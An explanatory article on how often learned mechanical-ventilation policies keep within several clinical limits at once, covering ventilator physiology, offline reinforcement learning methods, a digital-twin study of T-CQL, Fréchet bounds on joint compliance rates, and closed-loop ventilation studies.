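# Measuring how often a learned treatment policy keeps within all clinical limits at once

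## Learned ventilator policies and the limits they must keep

A learned treatment policy is a rule, fitted to data, that maps a patient's recorded state to a treatment choice. A policy for mechanical ventilation, for example, uses a patient's vital signs and blood tests to choose ventilator settings every few hours. Those settings must meet several clinical limits at once, keeping blood oxygen high enough, carbon dioxide low enough, and airway pressure low enough to avoid injuring the lung. The joint compliance rate is the share of cases in which every listed limit holds at the same time. It can be far lower than the share for any single limit, and a policy that scores well on other measures can score badly on it.

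### What a ventilator does and how it can injure

A ventilator pushes gas into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone, then lets it flow out. In invasive ventilation, the gas travels through a tube in the windpipe. *Biomedical engineer's guide to the clinical aspects of intensive care mechanical ventilation* (Major, Chiew and colleagues, 2018) defines four pressures within each breath, which clinicians measure in centimetres of water (cmH2O). Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure that remains in the lungs at the end of breathing out, and it helps keep the small air sacs (alveoli) from collapsing. Peak inspiratory pressure (PIP) is the highest airway pressure during the breath. Plateau pressure is the airway pressure during a short pause at the end of inflation, when flow has stopped and airway resistance no longer adds to the pressure. Driving pressure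 is plateau pressure minus PEEP, the part of the pressure that inflates the lung.

The clinician also sets the fraction of inspired oxygen (FiO2, 21% in ordinary air), the number of breaths per minute, and the ratio of inhalation time to exhalation time (the I:E ratio). In volume-controlled ventilation, the clinician fixes the volume of each breath, called the tidal volume, and the pressure results from it. In pressure-controlled ventilation, the clinician fixes the pressures, and the volume depends on how stiff the lung is. Driving pressure in that mode is roughly PIP minus PEEP, so a patient with a PIP of 24 and a PEEP of 10 has a driving pressure of about 14 cmH2O.

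Two measurements from an arterial blood sample, the pressure of oxygen (PaO2) and the pressure of carbon dioxide (PaCO2), show whether gas exchange is adequate. Both are in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). More inspired oxygen raises PaO2, and more PEEP also does in many patients because it holds more of the lung open. PaCO2 falls when more gas moves through the lungs each minute, which takes larger or more frequent breaths.

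Larger breaths can injure the lung. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* (Merola, Battaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes four overlapping ways in which a ventilator can cause damage: excessive pressure (barotrauma), overstretching (volutrauma), repeated collapse and reopening of alveoli (atelectrauma), and the inflammation that follows and can reach other organs (biotrauma). The amount of damage depends on more than peak pressure. In an early experiment that the paper recounts, Webb and Tierney severely injured rats by ventilating them at extreme pressures, but PEEP kept the lungs from filling with fluid at the same peak pressure. In acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, much of the lung holds no air, and an ordinary breath overstretches the small part that still does. Driving pressure tracks this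 overstretching better than tidal volume does, because it equals tidal volume divided by the lung's compliance (how easily it expands). Observational studies link driving pressures below 15 cmH2O with better survival.

Clinicians rely on such numbers partly because they have no direct test for the harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilator-induced lung injury*, note that it has no definitive diagnostic criteria. A pressure limit is therefore a proxy. It is imperfect because some regions of the lung may face damaging pressures even when every setting is within its recommended range, as the 2025 review *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury* points out.

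### Learning a policy from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for choosing a sequence of actions by their long-run results. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, applied it to ventilation in a system called VentAI. The *state* is a summary of the patient at one moment. For each four-hour step, VentAI reduces 44 features to one of 650 types of patient condition. The *action* is a choice of tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2, each divided into seven ranges, giving 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. VentAI scores survival +100 and death −100. An *episode* is the whole run of states and actions for one patient, covering up to 72 hours of ventilation in VentAI.

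VentAI and many later policies rest on Q-learning. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. The algorithm works through recorded steps and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the best value available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $b$ is any action available there. The step size $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the estimate, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates $Q$.

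Ventilator policies learn from fixed records of what clinicians did, because no hospital can let a program learn by trying bad settings on patients. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023) explain why it can be dangerous in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The maximum in the formula selects the action with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The records correct this error for actions clinicians chose often, but not for those they almost never chose, so the policy may recommend a rarely used setting because its estimate is too high.

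Several methods try to limit this overestimation. The Double Deep Q-Network (DDQN) uses two neural networks, one to choose the next action and the other to estimate its value, though it can still overestimate when it learns offline. Batch-Constrained Deep Q-Learning (BCQ) keeps the policy close to actions that occur in the records. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers value estimates for actions in general and raises them for the actions that clinicians took. Kondrup and colleagues used CQL to build DeepVent, which chooses among 343 combinations of the same three settings as VentAI. They evaluated it with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), an off-policy method that fits a model of the policy's expected total reward to recorded data. DeepVent scored 0.743, compared with 0.502 for the physicians in the same records.

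*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) lists later policies that attach a measure of uncertainty to each recommendation, policies that build clinical guidelines into the reward and the constraints, and policies for weaning patients off the ventilator. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) object to dividing the settings into ranges because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings, and because the division introduces a mismatch with the recorded data that can compromise safety.

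### A test against three limits

In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often each policy kept within a set of clinical limits in simulated patients, as well as scoring the policies on old records. Their training data came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of intensive-care records from Boston. They included 11,585 adults with at least two consecutive hours of pressure-controlled ventilation, for a total of 994,080 hours. They divided the hours into two-hour windows, filled gaps first by carrying the last value forward and then from similar records, and set aside a fifth of the data for testing.

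An action in this study has five parts: PEEP, FiO2, breaths per minute, the I:E ratio and the inspiratory pressure. Each part is divided into five to eight levels, which gives 6 × 8 × 7 × 5 × 8 = 13,440 combinations, about 39 times as many as VentAI had. The records contain roughly 497,000 windows, or about 37 per combination if they were spread evenly. Clinicians do not spread their choices evenly, so the overestimation problem is acute.

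The reward has a final part and a running part. At the end of an episode the policy receives +1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 if not. Yu and colleagues argue that mortality alone is a poor guide to the quality of ventilation, because it misses early lung injury that survivors carry with them. For every earlier step they therefore added

$$r_t=0.5\,\frac{\text{APACHE}_t-\text{APACHE}_{t+1}}{\text{APACHE}_{\max}}+0.5\,\frac{\text{DP}_t-\text{DP}_{t+1}}{\text{DP}_{\max}}$$

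APACHE is the APACHE-II score, a standard measure of how sick an intensive-care patient is, and DP is driving pressure. The denominators are the highest values in the dataset. A step earns reward when the patient becomes less sick or the driving pressure falls. The reward contains no term for PaO2, PaCO2 or PIP crossing a threshold. Driving pressure is related to PIP but can't substitute for it, because a PIP of 24 with a PEEP of 10 gives the same driving pressure, 14, as a PIP of 36 with a PEEP of 22.

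The new policy, T-CQL, is a version of Conservative Q-Learning with a Transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, so that it can use the patient's recent history as well as the current state. Its main safety device is a penalty in training:

$$\alpha_0\,e^{\beta u}\left[\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\right]$$

The first term in the brackets approximates the highest value the network gives any of the 13,440 actions. The second is the value of the action the clinician took. Training shrinks the gap between them, which lowers suspiciously high values for unrecorded actions. The factor in front depends on $u$, the variance of one of the network's outputs across the time steps of the patient's history, which Yu and colleagues treat as a sign of uncertainty. The penalty grows exponentially with $u$, so the policy stays closer to what clinicians did when $u$ is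 high. Another term discourages estimates that change a lot when one step is removed from the history.

For the bedside part of the test, Yu and colleagues used digital twins, which are physiological simulations fitted to patient data that predict the response to treatment. Their simulator uses equations that conserve mass to model how gas moves through the airways and alveoli into the blood and tissues. They generated 98 twins with acute respiratory failure, varying lung compliance, airway resistance and starting blood gases within a range calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital. In *Computational tools for personalizing treatment of acute respiratory failure*, a review from the same group, Saffaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "digital twin" for a model that continuously exchanges data with its patient, so the 98 simulations are digital twins only in a looser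 sense.

The test runs as a loop. A twin begins in its initial state, the policy picks the action it values most, the simulator computes the new blood gases and pressures, and the policy picks again. Yu and colleagues then checked three limits, which they drew from expert clinical guidance:

- PaO2 of at least 60 mmHg
- PaCO2 of at most 60 mmHg
- PIP of at most 35 cmH2O

The pressure limit differs from the other two because, in pressure-controlled ventilation, the settings determine PIP almost directly. A program could therefore block every combination of settings that would push PIP above 35. Whether PaO2 and PaCO2 stay in range depends on how the patient's lungs respond.

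### Two rankings of the same policies

The table shows the results in the twins alongside the FQE scores from the Boston records. The figures are means with standard deviations over five runs.

| Policy | All three limits met (%) | Driving pressure reduced (%) | FQE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 43.88 ± 0.15 | 37.76 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.01 |
| DDQN | 22.45 ± 2.58 | 20.41 ± 1.36 | none |
| BCQ | 41.83 ± 1.47 | 40.82 ± 0.95 | 0.63 ± 0.09 |
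| DeepVent (CQL) | 34.69 ± 1.63 | 33.67 ± 1.05 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |
| T-CQL | 47.96 ± 1.15 | 44.90 ± 0.92 | 0.87 ± 0.05 |

DDQN has no FQE score because Yu and colleagues dropped it from that analysis. For unusual patients, it predicted returns above 1, the maximum for an episode in the records when the running rewards are excluded. It also had the lowest compliance in the twins, so in this case the warning sign in the records agrees with the simulation result.

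T-CQL ranks first on both FQE and compliance, but the two measures rank the other three in opposite order. FQE puts DeepVent second, BCQ third and the clinicians last, while compliance puts the clinicians second, BCQ third and DeepVent last. DeepVent's FQE score is 0.33 higher than the clinicians', but it kept within the three limits about nine percentage points less often.

Yu and colleagues read the mismatch as a weakness of evaluation on old records. That is one possible explanation, but the two columns also differ in what they measure and in their patients. FQE estimates a reward based on survival, while the compliance column measures how well a policy keeps within limits, so a policy could do well on the first and badly on the second without any error in FQE. FQE also used Boston records, while compliance was measured in simulated Aachen patients. The study's methods included each policy's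 cumulative reward in the twins, which would help to separate the two explanations, but it is missing from the results.

The clinicians' row shows what happened when the simulator applied a policy derived from the Boston records to the Aachen twins. T-CQL's lead of four percentage points is therefore over that policy, not over the compliance that the Aachen intensivists achieved with their own patients. The Aachen intensivists used different settings. They chose a PEEP between 9 and 13 cmH2O in more than half of the two-hour periods, whereas Yu and colleagues describe 5 to 10 as the usual range in the Boston data.

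Much of the driving-pressure column repeats the first column, so it is only partly separate evidence that T-CQL protects the lung. Yu and colleagues compared driving pressures only where the gas-exchange targets held, so a twin that missed its oxygen target could not count as a success, however gentle its ventilator settings. If all the twins with reduced driving pressure also met the three limits, T-CQL lowered driving pressure in 94% of its compliant twins, compared with 98% for BCQ, 97% for DeepVent and 86% for the clinicians. On that assumption, T-CQL leads the driving-pressure column because more of its twins met the three limits.

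### What the compliance table leaves out

Yu and colleagues don't report how often the policies kept each limit separately. All the percentages match whole numbers of twins to within a hundredth of a point, and T-CQL's 47.96% is 47 of 98. The other 51 twins missed at least one limit. If all 51 missed only the pressure limit, the policy kept both gas limits in every twin and the pressure limit in 48%, and a simple cap on the settings might remove the breaches, though it could worsen gas exchange. If instead 17 missed only oxygen, 17 only carbon dioxide and 17 only pressure, the policy kept each limit in 83% of twins. The joint rate is the same in both cases, but an engineer would respond to them quite differently.

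The failure patterns, or exact combinations of limits met and missed, are also missing. Three limits allow eight combinations, and at least one limit fails in seven of them. A twin whose only failure is low oxygen may need a higher FiO2, while high carbon dioxide combined with excessive pressure is harder to correct, because larger breaths would clear the carbon dioxide but raise the pressure further.

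The results also don't show how many twins were already outside a limit when the simulation began. Without that number, 47 compliant twins could mean that the policy brought many patients into range, that it left alone those already in range, or that it pushed some out while bringing others in. In *Digital twins to analyse lung injury indices produced by a new protocol*, Joy, Bates and colleagues (2026) studied 98 twins of sedated patients on pressure-controlled ventilation, also from Aachen. The cohort is probably the same one, although neither paper confirms it. At the start, their mean PaCO2 was 45.6 mmHg and their mean driving pressure was 13.2 cmH2O. Adding a PEEP of 9 to 13 gives a PIP of very roughly 22 to 26. If these are the same twins, the average one began well inside the carbon dioxide and pressure limits, which makes joint rates below 50% rather surprising. Low oxygen may have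 been the common failure, or the policies may have driven twins out of a range they started in. Averages also hide the patients at the extremes, so only a baseline count would show how many twins started outside a limit.

It is also unclear what the rate counts. The percentages match whole numbers of twins, but Yu and colleagues describe the rate as a proportion of "times" and give no length for an episode. The spreads do not match whole numbers of twins either. One twin is worth 1.02 percentage points, so if five runs each counted whole twins, their standard deviation would be either zero or at least 0.4. The clinicians' spread is 0.15, which fits neither case.

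### Joint compliance rate and single-limit rate

An exact definition starts from the counted unit, which may be a moment, an episode or a patient. Let there be $n$ units and $k$ limits. For unit $i$ and limit $j$, write $m_{ij}=1$ if the unit meets the limit and $m_{ij}=0$ if it does not. The single-limit rate for limit $j$ is the share of units that meet it, whatever happens to the other limits:

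$$p_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_{ij}$$

The joint compliance rate is the share of units that meet every limit at the same time:

$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{k}m_{ij}$$

The product equals 1 only when all $k$ entries are 1, so any miss reduces the unit's contribution to zero, regardless of how many limits are missed or by how much. The failure pattern of unit $i$ is the list $(m_{i1},\dots,m_{ik})$, and there are $2^k$ possible patterns. Under the three limits of Yu and colleagues, a moment with a PaO2 of 72 mmHg, a PaCO2 of 63 mmHg and a PIP of 28 cmH2O has the pattern (1, 0, 1). It counts as a success in the single-limit rates for oxygen and pressure but as a failure in the joint rate.

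## How the joint rate relates to the rate for each limit

The single-limit rates $p_1,\dots,p_k$ narrow the joint compliance rate $J$ only to a range, which can be very wide when there are several limits. Where $J$ falls in that range depends on whether the failures occur in the same patients or in different ones.

### The highest and lowest possible joint rate

The upper end of the range for $J$ is the smallest single-limit rate. Every patient who meets all the limits also meets limit 1, so $J$ cannot exceed $p_1$, and the same holds for every other limit.

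The lower end comes from counting misses. The miss rate for limit $j$ is $1-p_j$. Add up the miss rates of all $k$ limits. A patient who misses one limit enters that sum once, and a patient who misses three enters it three times. Everyone with at least one miss therefore enters at least once, and the share of such patients, $1-J$, cannot be larger than the sum:

$$1-J\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)\;=\;k-\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j$$

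Rearranging gives $J\ge\sum p_j-(k-1)$. Since a share cannot be negative, the full range is

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j-(k-1)\Big)\;\le\;J\;\le\;\min_j\,p_j$$

The counting step is Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, and the two ends of the range are the Fréchet bounds. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, trace the inequality to George Boole in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet in 1935, and note that it holds however the events depend on each other.

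The lower and upper bounds on the joint rate cannot be tightened without more information, because both can occur. Suppose 90 of 100 patients meet each of three limits. If patients 1 to 10 miss only the oxygen limit, 11 to 20 only the carbon dioxide limit and 21 to 30 only the pressure limit, 70 patients meet all three. If the same ten patients miss all three limits, 90 patients meet all three.

If the limits are independent, meaning that knowing whether a patient meets some of them gives no information about the others, the joint rate is the product of the single-limit rates. For three limits each met by 90% of patients, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which falls between the lowest and highest possible joint rates.

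| Number of limits | Rate for each limit | Lowest joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Highest joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 81.0% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 51.2% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |

A policy that keeps each of ten limits 95% of the time may keep all ten at once only half the time. The number of conditions can also grow quickly. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, require an industrial controller to keep every limit at every time step with a stated probability, so each limit adds one condition per step.

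In most rows of the table the product lies much nearer the bottom of the range than the top. The reason is easier to see if the joint rate is written another way. Let $M$ be the average number of limits missed by the patients who miss at least one. Then

$$J=1-\frac{\sum_{j}(1-p_j)}{M}$$

With three limits at 90%, the miss rates add up to 30 points. The joint rate $J$ is 70% if every failing patient misses exactly one limit ($M=1$) and 90% if every failing patient misses all three ($M=3$). Under independence, $M$ is only about 1.11, because when misses are rare, a patient seldom misses two limits by chance. Multiplying the single-limit rates therefore gives nearly the worst-case joint rate, and it will badly understate the true one if misses cluster in the same patients.

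That is a reason not to estimate the joint rate by multiplying the individual rates when nobody has measured the dependence between them. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach for engineering models. When there is no defensible model of the dependence, it treats the joint probabilities as unknown, requires only that they agree with the individual probabilities, and reports the resulting range.

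The bounds also limit what the single-limit rates can be when only the joint rate is known. T-CQL's joint rate in the test by Yu and colleagues was 47.96%, so each of its single-limit rates must be at least that high. Its three miss rates must add up to at least 52.04%, so the largest is at least 17.3%. Its lowest single-limit rate is therefore between 48% and 82.7%. For the clinicians' policy, with a joint rate of 43.88%, the same calculation gives 43.9% to 81.3%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the published figures which policy did better on the limit it met least often.

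Designers use Boole's inequality to guarantee a minimum joint rate. If the miss rates for the separate limits add up to no more than 10%, the joint rate is at least 90%, however much the failures overlap. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, call this a safe approximation and note that a good way to divide the total allowed miss rate among the limits is usually hard to find. Dividing the 10% equally would require a success rate of 96.7% on each of three limits, or 99% on each of ten.

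### Winning on every limit and losing jointly

Because the same single-limit rates are compatible with a wide range of joint rates, ranking two policies by their single-limit rates can give the wrong order. Suppose two policies each treat 100 patients under two limits. Policy A misses the first limit in 20 patients and the second in 20 others. Policy B misses both limits in the same 30 patients. Policy A has the higher rate for each limit, 80% against 70%, but it keeps within both limits in only 60% of patients, against 70% for Policy B.

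| | First limit met | Second limit met | Both limits met | Patients with a miss | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Policy B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 60 |

Policy A's rate is ten percentage points higher than policy B's for each limit, but ten points lower for both limits together. B has more violations in total, but they occur in fewer patients. A report that listed only the single-limit rates would make A look better.

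For two limits, the correlation between meeting one and meeting the other accounts for the whole difference. Kavelaars, Mulder and Kaptein (2019), in *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials*, give the formula for a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. Solved for the joint rate, it reads

$$J=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, which is +1 for policy B and −0.25 for policy A. When both rates are 80%, −0.25 is the most negative correlation possible. A correlation of −1 would require exactly one of the two limits to fail in every patient. When both rates are high, a small negative correlation can therefore mean that the two limits never fail in the same patient.

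*A subcopula characterization of dependence for the Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution* (Erdely, 2024) uses a measure that avoids this problem and works for any number of limits. The measure is the gap between the joint rate and the independence product, divided by the largest gap possible in that direction. It is +1 when the joint rate is at its upper bound, 0 when the joint rate equals the product, and −1 when the joint rate is at its lower bound. Policy A scores −1 and policy B scores +1. With three or more limits, the score can be 0 even when the limits are dependent, because a positive association between one pair can cancel a negative association between another.

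None of this is needed when A's lower bound is above B's upper bound, because A's joint rate must then be higher. If A had met each limit in 90% of patients, its joint rate would have been at least 80%, and B's could not have exceeded 70%. This condition is harder to meet with more limits. With ten limits, each met in 95% of patients, A's joint rate is only guaranteed to be at least 50%, so a policy B that was worse on every limit could still have a higher joint rate.

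### What makes failures coincide or separate

#### Shared severity

Sicker patients tend to do worse on several measurements at once, which pushes the joint rate above the product of the rates for each limit. *Rapidly improving acute respiratory distress syndrome in COVID-19*, a study in several hospitals, compared three groups of ventilated patients. The median PaO2 was 97 mmHg in the group that improved rapidly and 67.5 mmHg in the sickest group, even though the sickest group was breathing 90% oxygen instead of 40%. The sickest group also had a higher median PaCO2 (47.5 mmHg, compared with 40) and a higher median plateau pressure (28 cmH2O, compared with 22.5).

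The upper quartiles matter more here, because limits are crossed at the extremes. At least a quarter of the sickest group had a PaCO2 of 62.3 mmHg or more, which is over the limit of 60 that Yu and colleagues used. In the rapidly improving group, the upper quartile was 45. For plateau pressure, the upper quartiles were 31 cmH2O in the sickest group and 24.5 in the rapidly improving group. *A combination of oxygenation and driving pressure can provide valuable information* similarly reports that peak and plateau pressures changed in parallel with severity in 370 patients with the same syndrome. These group figures make it likely that misses are concentrated in the sickest patients, though they don't show that the same person had both high carbon dioxide and high pressure.

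Differences in severity between patients raise the joint rate, and they raise it more when a small group of very sick patients accounts for most of the failures. Suppose that three limits are independent among patients of equal severity. If half the patients meet each limit 98% of the time and the other half 82% of the time, each single-limit rate is 90% and the joint rate is 74.6%, barely above the 72.9% for full independence. If instead 80% of patients meet each limit 99% of the time and the other 20% only 54% of the time, each single-limit rate is still 90%, but the joint rate is 80.8%.

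#### Trade-offs between treatments

A setting that helps a patient meet one limit can push the patient over another. The patients who miss one limit are then different from those who miss another, and the joint rate moves towards its lower bound.

*Evaluation of Positive End-Expiratory Pressure Strategies* compared ways of choosing PEEP in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome caused by COVID-19, including the level that gave the best oxygenation and the level at which the lungs expanded most easily. Among 12 patients with moderate or severe disease, the level chosen for oxygenation put plateau pressure above 30 cmH2O in eight, while the level chosen for ease of expansion did so in one. Among eight patients with mild disease, each method put one patient above 30 cmH2O. The samples are small and these results cover only pressure, but they suggest that the conflict between oxygen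 and pressure is mainly a problem in sicker patients. The physiology behind such conflicts determines whether some patients can meet every limit at all.

Severity and trade-offs can therefore have opposite effects on how often misses occur together in the same ward. The sickest patients are the most likely to miss a limit, and also the ones in whom meeting one limit is most likely to mean missing another. Which effect is larger depends partly on the policy. A policy that raises PEEP until oxygen is adequate may leave a very sick patient with a single miss, on pressure, while one that raises PEEP less may leave the same patient short of oxygen and still over the pressure limit. The dependence between misses in clinicians' records can't be assumed to hold for a learned policy that chooses different settings, so the new policy's joint rate has to be counted directly.

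#### Two limits on one variable

Sometimes logic alone determines how the failures depend on each other. Blood glucose can't be too low and too high at the same moment, so the joint rate for these two limits equals its lower bound. If glucose is below its range 4% of the time and above it 26% of the time, it is in range exactly 70% of the time.

Diabetes care already reports results this way. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* (Nishimura, Okada and colleagues, 2025) defines time in range as the share of time a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and defines time below and time above range as the corresponding shares. In *Feasibility of continuous glucose monitoring in an acute geriatric unit*, 40 patients spent on average 1.4% of the time below range and 31.9% above it. Subtracting both from 100% gives 66.7%, which differs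 from the reported time in range of 66.6% only because of rounding.

The same arithmetic connects the usual targets for time in each glucose range. *Time in range* gives these for most adults with diabetes as less than 4% of time below range, less than 25% above it and more than 70% within it. Anyone who meets the first two targets spends more than 71% of the time in range and so meets the third. But a patient could meet the third and miss the first, for example by being in range 75% of the time and dangerously low for 10%.

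By contrast, when two thresholds on the same measurement are in the same direction, the joint rate equals the rate for the stricter limit, which is the upper bound. For example, a glucose level above 250 mg/dL is also above 180, so every breach of the looser limit is a breach of the stricter one. Adding the looser limit to a list that already includes the stricter one therefore doesn't change the joint rate.

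It helps to settle these cases before applying the bounds to a longer list of limits. In the 4% and 26% example, the two single-limit rates are 96% and 74%, so the general upper bound for the pair is 74%, but the true joint rate is 70%. Entering the range as one limit with a rate of 70% removes this four-point gap from every later calculation.

### The table of failure patterns

When logic doesn't settle the dependence between limits, the complete answer is a table that counts the patients with each failure pattern. Kavelaars and colleagues use the same kind of table for clinical trials, where the entries are combinations of treatment successes and failures. The table below shows invented counts for the three ventilation limits from the test by Yu and colleagues.

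| PaO2 at least 60 | PaCO2 at most 60 | PIP at most 35 | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | met | 70 |
| missed | met | met | 8 |
| met | missed | met | 4 |
| met | met | missed | 3 |
| missed | missed | met | 3 |
| missed | met | missed | 2 |
| met | missed | missed | 6 |
| missed | missed | missed | 4 |

The joint rate is the first row, 70%. The rate for each limit is the sum of the four rows in which that limit is met, so the oxygen rate is 70 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 83%. The carbon dioxide rate is also 83%, and the pressure rate is 85%. Based on these three rates alone, the joint rate could be anywhere from 51% to 83%, and it would be their product, 58.6%, if the limits were met independently. The actual 70% is about 47% of the way from the product to the upper bound, which is the value of Erdely's measure for this table.

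In the table, ten of the 15 patients over the pressure limit (67%) also have too much carbon dioxide, compared with 17% of all patients. The correlation between meeting those two limits is 0.56, about twice the correlation for either pair that includes oxygen.

An engineer can use the same rows to work out how much a correction would raise the joint rate. If a new version of the policy corrected low oxygen in all 17 patients who have it and changed nothing else, the oxygen rate would rise by 17 points, to 100%, but the joint rate would rise by only eight, because the other nine patients also miss another limit. Correcting every pressure breach would add three points to the joint rate, and correcting every carbon dioxide breach would add four. Correcting both would add 13 points, rather than seven, because six more patients miss exactly those two limits.

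None of this can be recovered from the three single-limit rates. The table's eight rows must add up to 100%, so only seven of their values are free to vary, and the three single-limit rates leave four of those undetermined. For example, suppose one patient meets every limit and another misses both carbon dioxide and pressure. If we replace them with one who misses only carbon dioxide and one who misses only pressure, every single-limit rate stays the same, but the joint rate drops by one point. Doing this for all six patients who miss that pair lowers the joint rate from 70% to 64%.

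A report might also give the pairwise rates, the share of patients who meet each pair of limits. In the invented table these are 73% for oxygen with carbon dioxide, 74% for oxygen with pressure and 78% for carbon dioxide with pressure. Together with the single-limit rates, they make up six of the seven free numbers and narrow the possible range for the joint rate from 51–83% to 68–73%. The seventh number is the joint rate itself, and Erdely gives the formulas that turn all seven back into the full table.

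Pairwise rates do not always help this much. Erdely works through three events that each have a probability of 0.6, with every pair independent, so each pair has a joint probability of 0.36. The probability that all three occur can still be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28, whereas full independence would make it 0.216. This range narrows at higher rates. If a policy meets each of three limits 90% of the time and every pair is independent, the same formulas put the joint rate between 72% and 73%. So if the pairs are independent, checking the limits two at a time is nearly sufficient for a policy that rarely fails, but much less informative for one that fails often.

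For more limits, Ramachandra and Natarajan describe a general method. A computer treats the share of patients in each pattern of limits met and missed as an unknown, requires the shares to reproduce the known single and pairwise rates, and searches for the highest probability that a chosen number of events occur together. Searching for the lowest probability gives the lower bound. The number of unknowns doubles with every added limit, so ten limits produce 1,024 patterns. Counting patterns directly is much less work, because a study of 98 patients can contain at most 98 different patterns and the report needs to list only those that occur.

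The count requires every limit to be measured in the same patient, and hospital records often lack some of those measurements. A patient may have a continuous pressure recording but no blood sample from the same hour. Tabri (2026), in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*, shows that incomplete records can still narrow the range of possible joint rates if the overall rate for each limit is known from another source. In an example on family income, the highest possible share of families in the bottom fifth in all three generations falls from 20% to 11.25%, even though no record includes more than one generation's income.

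Measurements from separate groups of patients can narrow the possible range of the joint rate, even when no patient has both limits measured. Suppose 80% of all patients meet an oxygen limit and 80% meet a pressure limit, so the joint rate is between 60% and 80%. Half the patients have only an oxygen measurement, and 70% of them meet the oxygen limit. The other half must then meet it 90% of the time to bring the overall rate to 80%. That other half has only a pressure measurement, and 70% of them meet the pressure limit, so the first half must meet it 90% of the time. Each half therefore has one limit at 70% and the other at 90%, so the joint rate in each half, and overall, is between 60% and 70%.

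## Bedside studies that report joint and single rates side by side

Several hospital studies have counted, breath by breath, how often ventilation stayed within all clinical limits at once. They test INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop mode in which the ventilator measures the patient's response and changes its own settings. A clinician enters target ranges for carbon dioxide and oxygen. The mode then uses the Otis and Mead equations from respiratory physiology to set the breath size and breathing rate that need the least work and force, and follows further rules to adjust PEEP and FiO2. The studies show how a joint rate behaves when measured in real patients, but they don't show how well a learned treatment policy would perform, because the mode follows fixed rules.

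### How a breath gets its zone

The studies sort breaths into an optimal, an acceptable and a critical zone, most of them using four measurements. The ventilator records the tidal volume, in millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight (the weight expected from a person's height and sex), and the maximum airway pressure. The other two substitute for blood samples, which nobody can take at every breath. End-tidal carbon dioxide (etCO2) is the pressure of carbon dioxide in the exhaled gas at the end of a breath. Oxygen saturation (SpO2) is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, estimated by a light sensor on the skin.

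The thresholds below come from *Closed–Loop ventilation using sidestream versus mainstream capnography* (Nijbroek, Roozeman and colleagues, 2023), which adapted them from an earlier trial in cardiac surgery patients.

| Measurement | Optimal | Acceptable | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (ml/kg) | 8 or less | 8 to 12 | over 12 |
| Maximum pressure (cmH2O) | 30 or less | 31 to 36 | 36 or more |
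| etCO2 (mmHg) | 30 to 46 | 25 to 30, or 46 to 51 | under 25, or 51 or more |
| SpO2 (%) | 93 to 98, or any value from 93 up if FiO2 is at most 40% | 85 to 93, or 98 or more | under 85 |

A breath is optimal only if all four measurements are in the optimal column. It is critical if any of them is in the critical column, and acceptable otherwise. A breath with a tidal volume of 7, a pressure of 22, an SpO2 of 96% and an etCO2 of 52 is critical, although three of its four measurements are optimal.

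The optimal share is thus a joint compliance rate for the strict limits, counted per breath. Subtracting the critical share from 100% gives a second joint rate from the same recording, the share of breaths in which all four measurements stay within the wider, outer limits.

### Four limits in brain-injured patients

*Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients* (Goossen, Gavinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each measurement was within its limits and how often all of them were at once. The study, BRAVE, followed 20 patients with acute brain injury in an intensive care unit in Genoa. These patients need their carbon dioxide kept within a narrow range because it affects blood flow to the brain and pressure inside the skull, and both high and low levels are associated with worse outcomes.

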